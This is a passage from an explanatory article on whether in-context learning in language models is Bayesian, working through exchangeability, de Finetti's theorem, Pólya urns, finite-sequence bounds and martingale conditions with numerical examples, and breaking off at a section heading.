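# Does de Finetti's theorem give a test of whether in-context learning is Bayesian?

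## What are exchangeable sequences, and how do they bear on a language model's predictions?

In-context learning is a language model's improvement at a task from examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. One influential explanation is that the model's predictions match those of Bayesian inference, which assigns probabilities to the possible tasks and revises them with each example. Nobody can look up such probabilities inside a large model, but anyone with access to its outputs can examine its predictions. De Finetti's theorem, a result in probability theory from around 1930, connects one simple kind of Bayesian inference to predictions that do not depend on the order of the observations.

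### From the next token to the whole sequence

A language model's basic training task is to assign a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the tokens so far. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which a prompt states that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, then breaks off after "Marie Curie was". GPT-3, the 2020 OpenAI model that made in-context learning widely known, assigns the highest probability to "Polish", although the prompt never states that the task is to name nationalities. According to the Stanford AI Lab's plain-language account of the work, researchers found this puzzling because the training objective is next-token prediction and contains no instruction to learn from examples.

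Each prediction covers one step. The chain rule of probability turns the steps into a probability for a whole sequence, by multiplying them. For three items $x$, $y$ and $z$, in that order, it reads

$$p(x, y, z) = p(x) \times p(y \mid x) \times p(z \mid x, y)$$

The vertical bar means "given", and each further item adds one more factor, conditional on everything before it. If a model gives 1 a probability of 0.5 as the first symbol, 0.6 as the second after that 1, and then gives 0 a probability of 0.4 as the third, its probability for the sequence 110 is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.12. An item can also be a whole example made of several tokens, such as "Albert Einstein was German". Its probability is the product of the conditional probabilities of its tokens, so we can ask how the order of the examples matters while keeping the words inside each one in place.

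A predictor's predictive rule is the full list of next-item probabilities it gives after every possible history. A standard theorem shows that a predictive rule fixes exactly one assignment of probabilities to whole sequences of any length. *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (Aswadi, Ma and Wei, 2026) applies this theorem to transformers, the type of network behind most current language models. A model that outputs only one item at a time therefore has definite probabilities for both 110 and 101, and the two may differ.

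### Independent draws and exchangeable draws

Two draws are independent if learning the result of one leaves the probabilities for the other unchanged. A sequence is i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed) if each draw comes from the same source and, given that source, is independent of the others. Tosses of a coin with a known bias are the standard example.

A predictor that treats observations as independent cannot learn from them, as Fortini and Petrone (2024) explain in *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics*. Its prediction after a thousand observations is the same as its prediction after none. A predictor that learns must treat the observations as dependent, even if none physically influences the next, because each carries information about the others.

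An example in *Exchangeability and a Model of Biological Evolution* (Haddad, 2024) shows where that dependence comes from. A pocket holds two coins, one fair and one that lands heads with probability 2/3. Someone picks one at random and tosses it repeatedly. The tosses are i.i.d. given the coin, but they are not independent for an observer who doesn't know which coin was picked. The first toss lands heads with probability 7/12, about 0.583. A head makes the biased coin slightly more likely, which raises the probability of a second head to 25/42, about 0.595.

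The order of the tosses still does not matter. Two heads and a tail have probability 59/432 whether the tail comes first, second or last. Probability theorists call such a sequence exchangeable: its joint probability is the same for every reordering of its items. In symbols,

$$p(x_1, \dots, x_n) = p(x_{\sigma(1)}, \dots, x_{\sigma(n)})$$

for every permutation $\sigma$ of the positions, and for an infinite sequence this has to hold at every length $n$. Every i.i.d. sequence is exchangeable, since a product does not depend on the order of its factors. The pocket with two coins shows that the reverse is false.

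Exchangeability also requires more than the same odds at every position. Haddad's counterexample is a sequence that starts with the toss of a fair coin, recorded as 1 or 0, and then alternates. Each position is 1 with probability 1/2, but 101 has probability 1/2 while 110, a reordering of the same digits, has probability zero.

### The Pólya urn

The Pólya urn is the textbook example of draws that are exchangeable but dependent. The urn starts with one white and one black ball. At each step, we draw a ball at random, record 1 if it is white or 0 if it is black, and put it back with another ball of the same colour.

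Two whites and a black can come in three orders. The chain rule gives their probabilities directly, since the contents of the urn at each step fix the next prediction:

| Sequence | First draw | Second draw | Third draw | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/4 | 1/12 |
| 101 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 2/4 | 1/12 |
| 011 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 2/4 | 1/12 |

The individual steps differ and the products agree. The reason is visible in the fractions. The denominators are always 2, 3, 4, because the urn gains one ball per draw whatever its colour. The first white ball to come out contributes a numerator of 1 and the second a numerator of 2, whenever they appear, and the black balls follow the same pattern. Rearranging the draws only moves the numerators around. Mailler (2023), in *The Enduring Appeal of the Probabilist's Urn*, gives the general formula, which for $s$ whites in $n$ draws comes to

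$$\frac{s!\,(n-s)!}{(n+1)!}$$

where $s!$ is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to $s$. With two whites in three draws this is 2/24, or 1/12 again. A curious corollary is that every possible count of whites is equally likely. The three orders in the table add up to 1/4, and so do the orders for any other count from zero to three (for three whites, the single sequence 111 has probability 1/4 by itself).

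The predictive rule of the urn is easy to state. After $s$ whites in $n$ draws the urn holds $s+1$ white balls out of $n+2$, so the probability that the next ball is white is

$$\frac{s+1}{n+2}$$

The draws are dependent, because the probability of white is 1/2 at the start and 2/3 after one white. Any two draws have a correlation of 1/3, however far apart they are. Drawing a colour makes it more likely to be drawn again, and Mailler describes the urn as the simplest model of the rich getting richer. If the process runs forever, the proportion of white balls converges to a value that varies from run to run and is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

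### A coin of unknown bias

A coin has some unknown probability $\theta$ of landing heads. A Bayesian treats $\theta$ as uncertain and starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible values of $\theta$ before seeing any data. Under the uniform prior, every value between 0 and 1 is equally plausible.

For a given $\theta$, the sequence heads, heads, tails has probability $\theta \times \theta \times (1-\theta)$. Since $\theta$ is unknown, the Bayesian averages this over the prior:

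$$\int_0^1 \theta^2 (1-\theta)\, d\theta = \frac{1}{3} - \frac{1}{4} = \frac{1}{12}$$

The other two orders have the same $\theta^2(1-\theta)$ inside the integral, and so the same 1/12. This is the urn's number.

The Bayesian uses Bayes' rule to reweight each value of $\theta$ by how probable it made the data, and the result is the posterior. After two heads and a tail, the posterior is the curve $12\,\theta^2(1-\theta)$, which is highest at $\theta = 2/3$ and zero at 0 and 1. The Bayesian predicts the next toss by averaging over all values of $\theta$, weighted by the posterior, rather than using only the most probable one. This average is called the posterior predictive, and here it gives heads a probability of 3/5. The urn gives white the same probability, because after two whites and a black it contains three white balls and two black ones.

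With a uniform prior on a coin's probability of heads, the posterior predictive probability that the next toss is heads, after $s$ heads in $n$ tosses, is $(s+1)/(n+2)$. Pierre-Simon Laplace introduced this formula, now called the "rule of succession", in the eighteenth century. It gives a different prediction from treating the observed frequency as the true probability. After three heads in three tosses, the observed frequency would make another head certain, while Laplace's rule gives it a probability of 4/5.

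Other priors correspond to other urns. Random's *The Beta-Bernoulli Process*, a chapter of an online probability textbook, derives the predictions for the beta distributions, a family of priors with two adjustable numbers $a$ and $b$. After $s$ heads in $n$ tosses, the probability of heads on the next toss is $(a+s)/(a+b+n)$. An urn that starts with $a$ white and $b$ black balls gives the same predictions, with white in place of heads. Starting with ten balls of each colour is like having a strong prior opinion that the coin is roughly fair, so after three whites in a row the probability of a fourth is only 13/23, about 0.57.

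Two processes with the same predictive rule give every sequence the same probability, so an observer who sees only the colours and the tosses cannot tell the urn from the coin. Mailler notes that one can simulate the urn by drawing a number uniformly between 0 and 1, then flipping a coin with that bias each time to decide which ball to add. In the actual urn, nobody chooses a bias in advance, and the long-run proportion of white balls emerges from the draws.

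Fortini and Petrone make a related point with an ordinary urn whose contents are fixed but unknown. A person who thinks the order of the draws is irrelevant will assign probabilities as if someone had picked the contents from a prior, even though no one did. They take exchangeability to describe how a person uses information, not how the data are generated. Similarly, if a language model's predictions fit a prior, that does not show that they come from inference inside the network.

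### In-context learning as implicit Bayesian inference

Xie and colleagues proposed that in-context learning has the structure of the coin problem. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey, credits them with being the first to interpret it this way. In their picture, each training document has a hidden "concept" behind it. A short online biography, for instance, tends to run from name to nationality to occupation, and a model that has to predict the next token of such a document does better if it can work out which kind of document it is reading. When the model later receives a prompt full of examples, the same ability picks out the concept that the examples share. The prediction is then a posterior predictive:

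$$p(\text{output} \mid \text{prompt}) = \int p(\text{output} \mid \text{concept}, \text{prompt})\; p(\text{concept} \mid \text{prompt})\; d(\text{concept})$$

The concept takes the place of $\theta$. On this view, the averaging comes from training on text with this hidden structure. It is "implicit" in that nobody programmed it.

Xie and colleagues supported the proposal with a proof and an experiment. The proof assumes that the model has fitted its training distribution perfectly, and that this distribution is a mixture of hidden Markov models, which generate text by moving between unobserved states and emitting tokens. A prompt differs from the training documents, because biographies do not jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". They showed that the prediction still becomes optimal as the number of examples grows, provided that the examples give more information about the right concept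 than is lost through the unnatural transitions between them. In the experiment, they trained small networks on about ten million tokens of synthetic text generated from five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number of examples in the prompt and with their length. When they trained on a single concept, so that there was no concept to infer, extra examples did not help.

The evidence from full-sized language models is less conclusive. The Stanford AI Lab describes tests on twelve models, the largest with 175 billion parameters, in which researchers replaced the correct answers in the prompt's examples with random ones and accuracy barely dropped. This makes sense if the examples mainly serve to locate a task the model already learned in training, since random answers leave the examples' format and subject matter intact. But the lab also describes an invented task, with sports mapped to animals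 and vegetables to sports, that GPT-3 could learn, and there the pairing of inputs and outputs did matter. A Bayesian explanation can fit both findings if the model's assumed prior is adjusted, so neither is much of a test of whether in-context learning is Bayesian.

The hypothesis still has support. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) reports that a transformer trained on synthetic tasks reproduces the behaviour of the exact Bayesian predictor. In *Learning Source Structure*, Feder and Urbanke (2026) trained small transformers on the coin problem above, one on coins with biases drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the other only on coins with a bias of 0.2 or 0.8. On coins of the second kind, the second network's total prediction loss over 256 tosses was 2.293 bits lower than the first's, close to the 2.290-bit difference between the two exact Bayesian predictors.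 In this experiment, though, the researchers chose the prior and could calculate the right answer. Nobody knows what the prior would be for a model trained on a large share of the internet, so there is no right answer to compare its predictions with.

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, observe that many influential papers assume, often implicitly, that the examples in a prompt are i.i.d. and thus exchangeable. If that assumption is right, a Bayesian who knows it should make the same predictions whatever order the examples come in. Xie and colleagues also generate the examples independently, but they train the model on connected documents, so under the model's own probabilities the examples are not independent even once the concept is known. When they tried the same four examples in all 24 possible orders, the accuracy of one of their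 small transformers varied by 10 to 40%.

### Can the match become a check?

The urn matches the coin purely in its predictions, and we can look for the same sort of pattern in a model's predictions, without knowing the prior, by comparing them with each other. Suppose a predictor gives 1 and 0 equal chances at first, and afterwards always gives probability 2/3 to a repeat of the last symbol. By the chain rule, it gives probability 1/9 to 110 and to 011, but 1/18 to 101. No prior over the bias of a coin can produce these numbers, because a coin of any bias gives all three sequences the same probability, and so does any average over coins.

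This argument shows that if there is a prior over i.i.d. sources, order cannot matter. A check that could also come out in a model's favour needs the converse, that if predictions don't depend on order, a prior exists. *Pre-training and in-context learning IS Bayesian inference a la De Finetti* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2024) takes up this converse for language models, following de Finetti's own view that one should model sequences of observable things without starting from assumptions about hidden parameters. With the urn, someone could do the integral and see that a uniform prior fits. A language model gives us no formula to integrate, only a very long list of next-token probabilities, so the question is whether finding that these don't depend on order would be enough to guarantee that they come from some prior.

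## Why does ignoring order amount to having a prior?

If a predictor's probabilities don't depend on order at any sequence length, they match exactly one prior over i.i.d. sources. Bruno de Finetti proved this for sequences of 0s and 1s, and he set out the theorem and the philosophy behind it in *La prévision* (1937).

### The theorem for 0s and 1s

Suppose that a predictor assigns probabilities to 0–1 sequences of every length, and that these make the infinite sequence exchangeable. Then there is exactly one probability distribution $\pi$ over the numbers from 0 to 1 such that every sequence of $n$ items with $s$ ones has probability

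$$p(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \int_0^1 \theta^s (1-\theta)^{n-s}\, d\pi(\theta)$$

The right-hand side is what a Bayesian would compute for a coin of unknown bias $\theta$ with prior $\pi$. The notation $d\pi(\theta)$ means "averaged over $\theta$, weighted by $\pi$". It covers smooth priors, like the uniform one, and priors that put all their weight on a few values, as with the pocket holding two coins. Mathematicians call such an average a mixture of i.i.d. sequences, and $\pi$ its mixing distribution.

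The theorem also identifies $\pi$. As an exchangeable sequence grows, its proportion of 1s converges to a limit, and $\pi$ is the probability distribution of that limit. So $\theta$ is a long-run frequency defined entirely by the items themselves, and it does not have to be a hidden cause. In principle, someone could approximate an exchangeable predictor's prior by generating many very long sequences from it and plotting the proportion of 1s in each.

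The prior can also be recovered from the probabilities of unbroken runs of 1s. For a run of $m$ ones, the formula reduces to the average of $\theta^m$ under $\pi$. Haddad explains that only one $\pi$ can produce these averages, because they fix the average of every polynomial in $\theta$, and polynomials can approximate any continuous function on $[0,1]$. In the Pólya urn, runs of one, two and three whites have probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, and a run of $m$ whites has probability $1/(m+1)$. This is the average of $\theta^m$ under the uniform prior, so no other prior fits the urn.

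The variance of the prior is $p(11) - p(1)^2$, so the probabilities of the first two runs are enough to compute it. For the pocket with two coins, it is 25/72 − (7/12)² = 1/144, the variance of a bias that is equally likely to be 1/2 or 2/3.

### A sketch of the proof

Haddad's elementary proof first shows that the frequencies settle down. Write $f_n$ for the proportion of 1s among the first $n$ items. Exchangeability means that every pair of positions has the same joint probabilities, so the expected squared gap between an earlier frequency and a later one depends on very little. Multiplying out the square gives, for $m > n$,

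$$E\left[(f_m - f_n)^2\right] = p(10)\left(\frac{1}{n} - \frac{1}{m}\right)$$

where $E$ stands for the expected value and $p(10)$ is the probability that the sequence starts with 1 and then 0. In the Pólya urn $p(10)$ is 1/6, so the expected squared gap between the frequency after 100 draws and the frequency at any later point is below 1/600. That corresponds to a typical gap of about 0.04. As $n$ grows the gap shrinks to nothing, and the frequencies converge to some limit, which we can call $\Theta$. A similar calculation shows that the frequency along every third position, or along any other endless subset of positions, converges to the same $\Theta$.

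In the next step of the proof, we replace the early items with later ones. For example, the probability of the sequence 110 is the probability that item 1 is a 1, item 2 is a 1 and item 3 is a 0. By exchangeability, this probability stays the same if we replace item 1 with item 4, item 7, item 10 and so on. The average over these replacements therefore equals the original probability, and in that average, the proportion of 1s among items 4, 7, 10 and so on takes the place of the condition "item 1 is a 1". As we include more items, that proportion converges to $\Theta$.

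Doing the same to item 2 with items 5, 8, 11 and so on produces another factor of $\Theta$. Item 3, which has to be a 0, produces $1-\Theta$ from items 6, 9, 12 and so on. The result is

$$p(110) = E\left[\Theta \times \Theta \times (1-\Theta)\right]$$

which is the formula in the theorem, with $\pi$ as the distribution of $\Theta$. The same steps work for any other sequence. The argument needs an endless supply of later items to average over, and this is why the theorem is about infinite sequences.

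### Why conditioning on the past is then Bayesian updating

The theorem is about the probabilities of whole sequences, while a language model gives next-item predictions. By the chain rule, the probability that the next item is 1 is the probability of the history followed by a 1, divided by the probability of the history alone. If both are mixtures over the same $\pi$, this becomes

$$p(1 \mid x_1, \dots, x_n) = \frac{\int \theta \cdot \theta^s(1-\theta)^{n-s}\, d\pi(\theta)}{\int \theta^s(1-\theta)^{n-s}\, d\pi(\theta)}$$

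Since $\theta^s(1-\theta)^{n-s}$ is the probability of the data given $\theta$, this fraction is the average of $\theta$ under the posterior, which is the posterior predictive.

Suppose a coin from the pocket with two coins has given two heads and a tail. The predictor's probability that the next toss is heads is the probability of those three tosses followed by a head, 209/2592, divided by the probability of the three tosses, 59/432, or about 0.590. A Bayesian gets the same number by averaging over the coins. The fair coin gives the three tosses probability 1/8 and the biased coin gives them 4/27, so the posterior weights are 27/59 and 32/59, and the weighted average of 1/2 and 2/3 is about 0.590. The first calculation uses only the predictor's outputs. So after every history to which it gives positive probability, an exchangeable predictor makes the same prediction as a Bayesian with prior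 $\pi$, whether or not anything inside it represents $\pi$.

### More than two symbols

Language models choose among many thousands of tokens. Hewitt and Savage (1955), in *Symmetric measures on Cartesian products*, extended the theorem far beyond 0s and 1s. In the general version, a probability distribution $F$ over all possible items takes the place of the single number $\theta$:

$$p(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \int F(x_1) \times \dots \times F(x_n)\; d\pi(F)$$

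With six symbols, $F$ is a die with unknown bias and $\pi$ is a prior over biased dice. The proportions of all the symbols converge together, and $\pi$ is the distribution of their limit, so $\pi$ is still unique.

The general theorem needs a mild condition on the space of items. Lester Dubins and David Freedman constructed an exchangeable sequence, in an unusual space, that is not a mixture of i.i.d. sequences. According to *Generalizing the de Finetti–Hewitt–Savage theorem* (2020), the distribution in their example is not "tight", which means roughly that no compact part of the space holds nearly all of its probability. The condition holds for language models because the possible strings of tokens can be put in a list, and a finite part of that list always holds nearly all the probability.

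The greater generality weakens the conclusion in one respect. When the items are whole examples, $F$ can be any distribution over strings, and the prior can spread over all such distributions. Fortini and Petrone note that narrowing the prior to a family with a few parameters requires further information. If a model's predictions for prompts about famous people's nationalities were exchangeable, some prior would fit them, but the "sources" in that prior might not resemble anything a person would call a task.

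### Why finite sequences are different

An urn holds one white ball and one black ball, and we draw both without replacement. White-then-black and black-then-white each have probability 1/2, so the pair is exchangeable. But no prior over $\theta$, the chance of drawing white, gives these probabilities. Two whites have probability zero, so the average of $\theta^2$ would have to be zero. Then $\theta$ would be certain to be zero, and the first ball could never be white.

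This pair is an extreme case because we cannot extend it even to three exchangeable draws. Exchangeability would require every pair of draws to differ in colour, but among any three balls of two colours, at least two match.

The problem also arises for predictors that rule nothing out. Suppose a predictor gives 1 and 0 equal chances for the first item, and for the second gives probability 0.4 to a repeat and 0.6 to a switch. It is a mild version of the gambler's belief that a different result is due. The probabilities of the four pairs are:

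| Pair | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.5 × 0.4 | 0.20 |
| 00 | 0.5 × 0.4 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.5 × 0.6 | 0.30 |
| 01 | 0.5 × 0.6 | 0.30 |

The pair is exchangeable because 10 and 01 have the same probability. But under any mixture, $p(11)$ is the average of $\theta^2$, which is never less than the square of the average of $\theta$. If $\theta$ averages 0.5, $p(11)$ must be at least 0.25. A prior that produced 0.20 would need a variance of −0.05, which is impossible. When each symbol has probability 1/2, $p(11)$ can be anywhere from 0 to 0.5 for an exchangeable pair, but only from 0.25 to 0.5 for a mixture.

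Drawing without replacement from an urn with three white and three black balls gives exactly these predictions for the first two draws. After one white ball, two of the remaining five are white, which gives 0.4, and after one black ball, three are white, which gives 0.6. We can extend this predictor to six exchangeable items by drawing all the balls, but not to seven, because with this much negative correlation between every pair of items, the number of 1s among seven would have a negative variance. So checking that a predictor treats 10 and 01 alike doesn't establish that it fits a prior, and in this example even checking every sequence up to length six wouldn't.

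### What a finite context window allows

Every model has a context window, a maximum length of text that it can take as input. If a model handles longer text by discarding the oldest items, its prediction may still depend on the order of the items, because moving an old item to the end brings it back into the window. The infinite version of de Finetti's theorem therefore does not strictly apply to such a model.

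Persi Diaconis and David Freedman worked out how much is lost, in *Finite Exchangeable Sequences* (1980). They considered the first $k$ items of an exchangeable sequence of length $n$ and asked how far their probabilities can be from those of the closest mixture of i.i.d. sequences. Their measure was the variation distance, which is twice the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If each item can take $c$ values, the distance is at most

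$$\frac{2ck}{n}$$

and if the number of values is unlimited, it is at most $k(k-1)/n$.

Suppose we write the $n$ items on $n$ balls in an urn. Exchangeability makes every order of the balls equally likely, so the first $k$ items are $k$ draws without replacement from the urn, whose contents are uncertain. If we put each ball back after drawing it, the draws are i.i.d. given the contents, and averaging over the contents gives a mixture of i.i.d. sequences. The two ways of drawing can differ only if some ball comes up twice. There are $k(k-1)/2$ pairs of draws, and each pair has a 1 in $n$ chance of being the same ball, so the chance of a repeat is at most $k(k-1)/(2n)$. The definition of variation distance doubles this, which gives the bound $k(k-1)/n$. When there are only a few possible values, drawing the same ball twice matters less, and the bound with $c$ in it is better once $k$ is large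 enough.

Suppose that a context window holds 1,000 items and that a model's predictions are exactly exchangeable across all of them. Halving the two bounds gives the largest possible error in the probability of any event:

| Items considered ($k$) | Two possible values | Unlimited values |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.045 |
| 20 | 0.04 | 0.19 |
| 100 | 0.20 | no useful limit |

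Exchangeability therefore still comes close to guaranteeing a prior for short stretches of a long window. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the bound containing $c$ is useless at this length, so the column for unlimited values is the relevant one. Diaconis and Freedman gave examples showing that neither rate can be improved in general. Later work has found similar bounds for other measures of distance. *Finite de Finetti bounds in relative entropy* (2024) gives tight bounds for a measure from information theory, and these do not depend on how many values an item can take.

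The guarantee weakens as $k$ approaches $n$. Suppose a predictor's probabilities treat the 1,000 items as a shuffled list of exactly 500 ones and 500 zeros. Its early predictions are close to those for a fair coin. After a single 1, for example, the probability of another is 499/999. But after 999 items, it predicts the last item with certainty. The predictor is exchangeable over the whole window, but no prior over coins gives its predictions near the end.

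*A Third Information-Theoretic Approach* (2023) describes an earlier proof by Diaconis, for sequences of 0s and 1s, that treats exchangeable distributions as points in a geometric shape whose corners are distributions like the shuffled list. Every exchangeable distribution over $n$ items is an average of these corners, which means it is a mixture of urns emptied without replacement. A finite exchangeable predictor therefore always fits a prior over the contents of urns, but it fits a prior over i.i.d. sources only approximately.

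### Exchangeability as a judgement

De Finetti cared about exchangeability for philosophical reasons. He held that a probability is a person's degree of belief, measured by the bets that person would accept. This view works well for elections and horse races, but it is harder to apply to probabilities that look like physical facts. *The subjective theory*, a book chapter on this school of thought, gives the example of the chance that an atom of a uranium isotope decays within a year. The phrase "a coin with an unknown probability of heads" raises a similar difficulty, because a person's degree of belief is not an unknown quantity to be discovered.

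Exchangeability let de Finetti avoid assuming independent trials with an unknown probability. A person only has to judge that the order of some observable events is irrelevant, and the theorem then gives the same formula that other statisticians had obtained from that assumption. In the preface to his 1974 treatise, which *PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST (Part IV)* excerpts in English, he wrote that the result "acts as a bridge connecting this new approach with the old".

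On this view, two people can look at the same events and disagree about whether they are exchangeable. An engineer who suspects that a machine is wearing out cares whether its defective parts came early or late. A colleague who doesn't suspect this may care only about how many there were. Neither has made a mathematical mistake. Similarly, a researcher can write a prompt from coin tosses that she knows are i.i.d., and the model's probabilities for that prompt can still depend on the order of the tosses.

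### Three meanings of "coherent with a prior"

De Finetti called a person's betting odds "coherent" if no opponent can choose stakes that make the person lose whatever happens. This condition is much weaker than exchangeability. Suppose someone will pay 6 euros for a ticket worth 10 if the next symbol is 1, and also 6 euros for a ticket worth 10 if it is 0. An opponent who sells both tickets collects 12 euros and pays out 10. *The subjective theory* proves that odds avoid all such losses exactly when they obey the ordinary axioms of probability.

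Every language model meets this requirement automatically, because its next-token probabilities add up to 1 by construction and the chain rule defines the probabilities of longer sequences. The theorem mentioned earlier, that any predictive rule fixes one assignment of probabilities to whole sequences, is due to Cassius Ionescu-Tulcea. Any such rule can also be described as Bayesian. Let each complete, infinite sequence be a hypothesis, and let the model's own probabilities be the prior over them. Each new item eliminates the sequences that disagree with it, and renormalizing the probabilities of the rest gives the model's next prediction. This is true of a predictor that always gives probability 2/3 to a repeat of the last symbol, and even of one filled in with arbitrary probabilities. Testing whether a model is Bayesian in this sense is therefore uninformative, since every model would pass.

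Not every predictor fits a prior over i.i.d. sources. The predictor that favours repeats does not, though it may fit a wider prior, over sources with memory, under which order matters. Laplace's rule fits a prior over i.i.d. sources, and so does a predictor that gives 1 a probability of 0.5 after every history, because its prior can put all its weight on a fair coin. This second predictor learns nothing from the history, so exchangeability alone is not evidence of in-context learning.

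Fitting one particular prior is an even stronger requirement. Laplace's rule, for example, fits only the uniform prior. Feder and Urbanke could check for such a match because they chose the prior from which they drew their training coins. A model could be perfectly exchangeable and still fail this check if its predictions fitted a different prior from the one that generated its data.

De Finetti's theorem tests only whether the predictions fit some prior over i.i.d. sources.

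## Which properties of the predictions have to be checked?

Exchangeability is equivalent to two conditions on the next-item predictions, each of which compares only a few predictions at a time. Testing exchangeability directly from its definition would require comparing the probability of every sequence with the probabilities of all its reorderings. This is infeasible even for one ordinary prompt, because twenty different examples have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible orders.

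### The order condition and the swap condition

Fortini, Ladelli and Regazzini proved the equivalence in 2000, and Fortini and Petrone restate it in their review. The order condition is that the prediction for the next item depends on which items came before and not on their order. The swap condition is that, after any history, the next two items are as probable in one order as in the other. If $h$ is the history and $a$ and $b$ are two possible items, the swap condition reads

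$$p(a \mid h)\; p(b \mid h, a) = p(b \mid h)\; p(a \mid h, b)$$

An infinite sequence is exchangeable if and only if its predictive rule meets both conditions at every step, including the first, when the history is empty.

Exchangeability implies the order condition because each prediction is a ratio of two sequence probabilities, and reordering the history changes neither of them. It implies the swap condition for the same reason. Conversely, the two conditions together imply exchangeability. We can reach any reordering of a sequence by repeatedly exchanging two neighbours. To turn 110 into 011, for example, we exchange the last two items and then the first two. An exchange doesn't affect the predictions for items before the pair. By the swap condition, the pair contributes the same factor in either order. The items after the pair now follow a history with the same contents in a different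 order, so by the order condition their predictions don't change either. The probability of the whole sequence therefore doesn't change with any exchange, so it is the same for every reordering.

For sequences of 0s and 1s, a predictor that meets the order condition needs only two numbers: how many items there have been, and how many of them were 1s. Write $f(n,s)$ for the probability it gives to a 1 after $s$ ones in $n$ items. The swap condition becomes

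$$f(n,s)\,\bigl(1 - f(n+1,s+1)\bigr) = \bigl(1 - f(n,s)\bigr)\, f(n+1,s)$$

The left side is the probability of a 1 and then a 0, and the right side is the probability of a 0 and then a 1. For Laplace's rule, $f(n,s) = (s+1)/(n+2)$, the two sides are

$$\frac{s+1}{n+2} \times \frac{n-s+1}{n+3} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{n-s+1}{n+2} \times \frac{s+1}{n+3}$$

which are equal for every $n$ and $s$.

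If we already know that a predictor meets the order condition, we only have to check 1,225 of these equations for sequences of up to 50 items. Checking the order condition itself is more work, because about 126 trillion different histories of 50 items contain exactly 25 ones, and the predictor has to make the same prediction after all of them.

### Why using only the counts is not enough

It is tempting to stop at the order condition, since it sounds like just what "ignoring order" means. But take a predictor that averages Laplace's rule with a constant 1/2:

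$$g(n,s) = 0.25 + 0.5 \times \frac{s+1}{n+2}$$

It uses only the counts, so it meets the order condition perfectly. The chain rule gives these probabilities for two 1s and a 0:

| Sequence | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 110 | 0.5 × 0.5833 × 0.375 | 0.1094 |
| 101 | 0.5 × 0.4167 × 0.5 | 0.1042 |
| 011 | 0.5 × 0.4167 × 0.5 | 0.1042 |

No prediction depends on the order of the history, but the probability of the whole sequence still depends on its order. The swap condition fails after the first 1, where "1 then 0" is slightly more probable than "0 then 1".

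The rule goes wrong because it never updates its weights. A Bayesian who gives probability 1/2 to a fair coin and 1/2 to a coin with a uniformly distributed bias makes the same first two predictions as the rule. Both hypotheses give the first toss probability 1/2, so that toss is no evidence for either, and the prediction after one head is again 0.5833. But two heads in a row have probability 1/3 under the uniform prior and only 1/4 under the fair coin, so the Bayesian moves some weight to the uniform prior and gives a third head probability 9/14, or about 0.643. The rule keeps both weights at 1/2 and gives 0.625. If we use the Bayesian's figure in the first row of the table, the probability of 110 becomes 0.1042, the same as the others.

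A theorem by Diaconis and Ylvisaker, which Fortini and Petrone also cover, shows that the averaged rule is not exchangeable, without any calculation of sequence probabilities. Suppose that an exchangeable predictor of 0s and 1s learns from its data and that its prediction is always a linear function of the proportion of 1s so far. Then its prior must be a beta distribution, and its predictions must approach the observed proportion as the data accumulate. The averaged rule is linear in the proportion, but in the long run its prediction is only halfway between 1/2 and the observed proportion.

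A rule that Hill proposed for predicting real numbers has the same problem. After $n$ numbers, the rule gives the next one an equal chance of falling into each of the $n+1$ gaps that they create. The gaps don't depend on the order in which the numbers arrived, but Hill proved that no exchangeable sequence has these predictions, as Dreassi, Leisen and colleagues (2026) recount in *Some cautionary tales about Bayesian predictive inference*. They accept Hill's rule as an estimate of an unknown distribution, a use that doesn't require the predictions to fit together into one joint distribution. Someone who only ever asked an order-invariant language model for one prediction at a time could defend it in the same way, but they would have to give up the claim that its predictions fit a prior.

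Machine-learning researchers have made this mistake too. According to *Architectural and Inferential Inductive Biases For Exchangeable Sequence Modeling* (2025), earlier transformer designs meant to achieve exchangeability enforced only the order condition.

### The martingale condition

A predictor also has implied predictions for later positions. To find the probability of a 1 two steps ahead, we average over what the next item might be:

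$$p(x_{n+2} = 1 \mid h) = p(1 \mid h)\, p(1 \mid h, 1) + p(0 \mid h)\, p(1 \mid h, 0)$$

The martingale condition requires that, after any history $h$, the prediction for every later position equals $p(1 \mid h)$, the prediction for the next item. If the predictions for the next two positions agree after every history, the predictions for all later positions agree too.

Olav Kallenberg studied the condition in 1988. In *Limit theorems for a class of identically distributed random variables*, Berti, Pratelli and Rigo (2004) called sequences that satisfy it "conditionally identically distributed", or c.i.d., because all the future items have the same distribution given the past. The condition requires the prediction to be a martingale, which is a quantity whose expected next value is its present value. The prediction can rise or fall when the next item arrives, but the average change, calculated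 with the predictor's own probabilities, must be zero.

Falck and colleagues point out that items a model generates itself contain no new information about the source of the data, so adding them to the prompt should not shift the model's predictions on average. If it does, the predictions violate the martingale property, and the model is treating its own output as evidence. They call this "introspective hallucination".

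Every exchangeable predictor satisfies the martingale condition, because the swap condition alone guarantees it. If swapping the next two items doesn't change their joint probability, each symbol is equally likely in either position. With two symbols, the swap and martingale conditions are the same equation. After a given history, the probability of a 1 in the next position is $p(11) + p(10)$, and the probability of a 1 in the position after that is $p(11) + p(01)$. The martingale condition requires these to be equal, which reduces to the swap condition, $p(10) = p(01)$.

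With three symbols, the martingale condition is weaker. Suppose that the first item is A, B or C with equal probability. Each later item repeats the first with probability 1/3, is the letter after it in the cycle A, B, C, A with probability 1/2, and is the letter before it with probability 1/6, regardless of the items in between. At any point in the sequence, the predictions for all later positions are the same, so the martingale condition holds. But the sequence starts with AB with probability 1/6 and with BA with probability 1/18, so it is not exchangeable.

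### A rule that passes the martingale condition and fails on order

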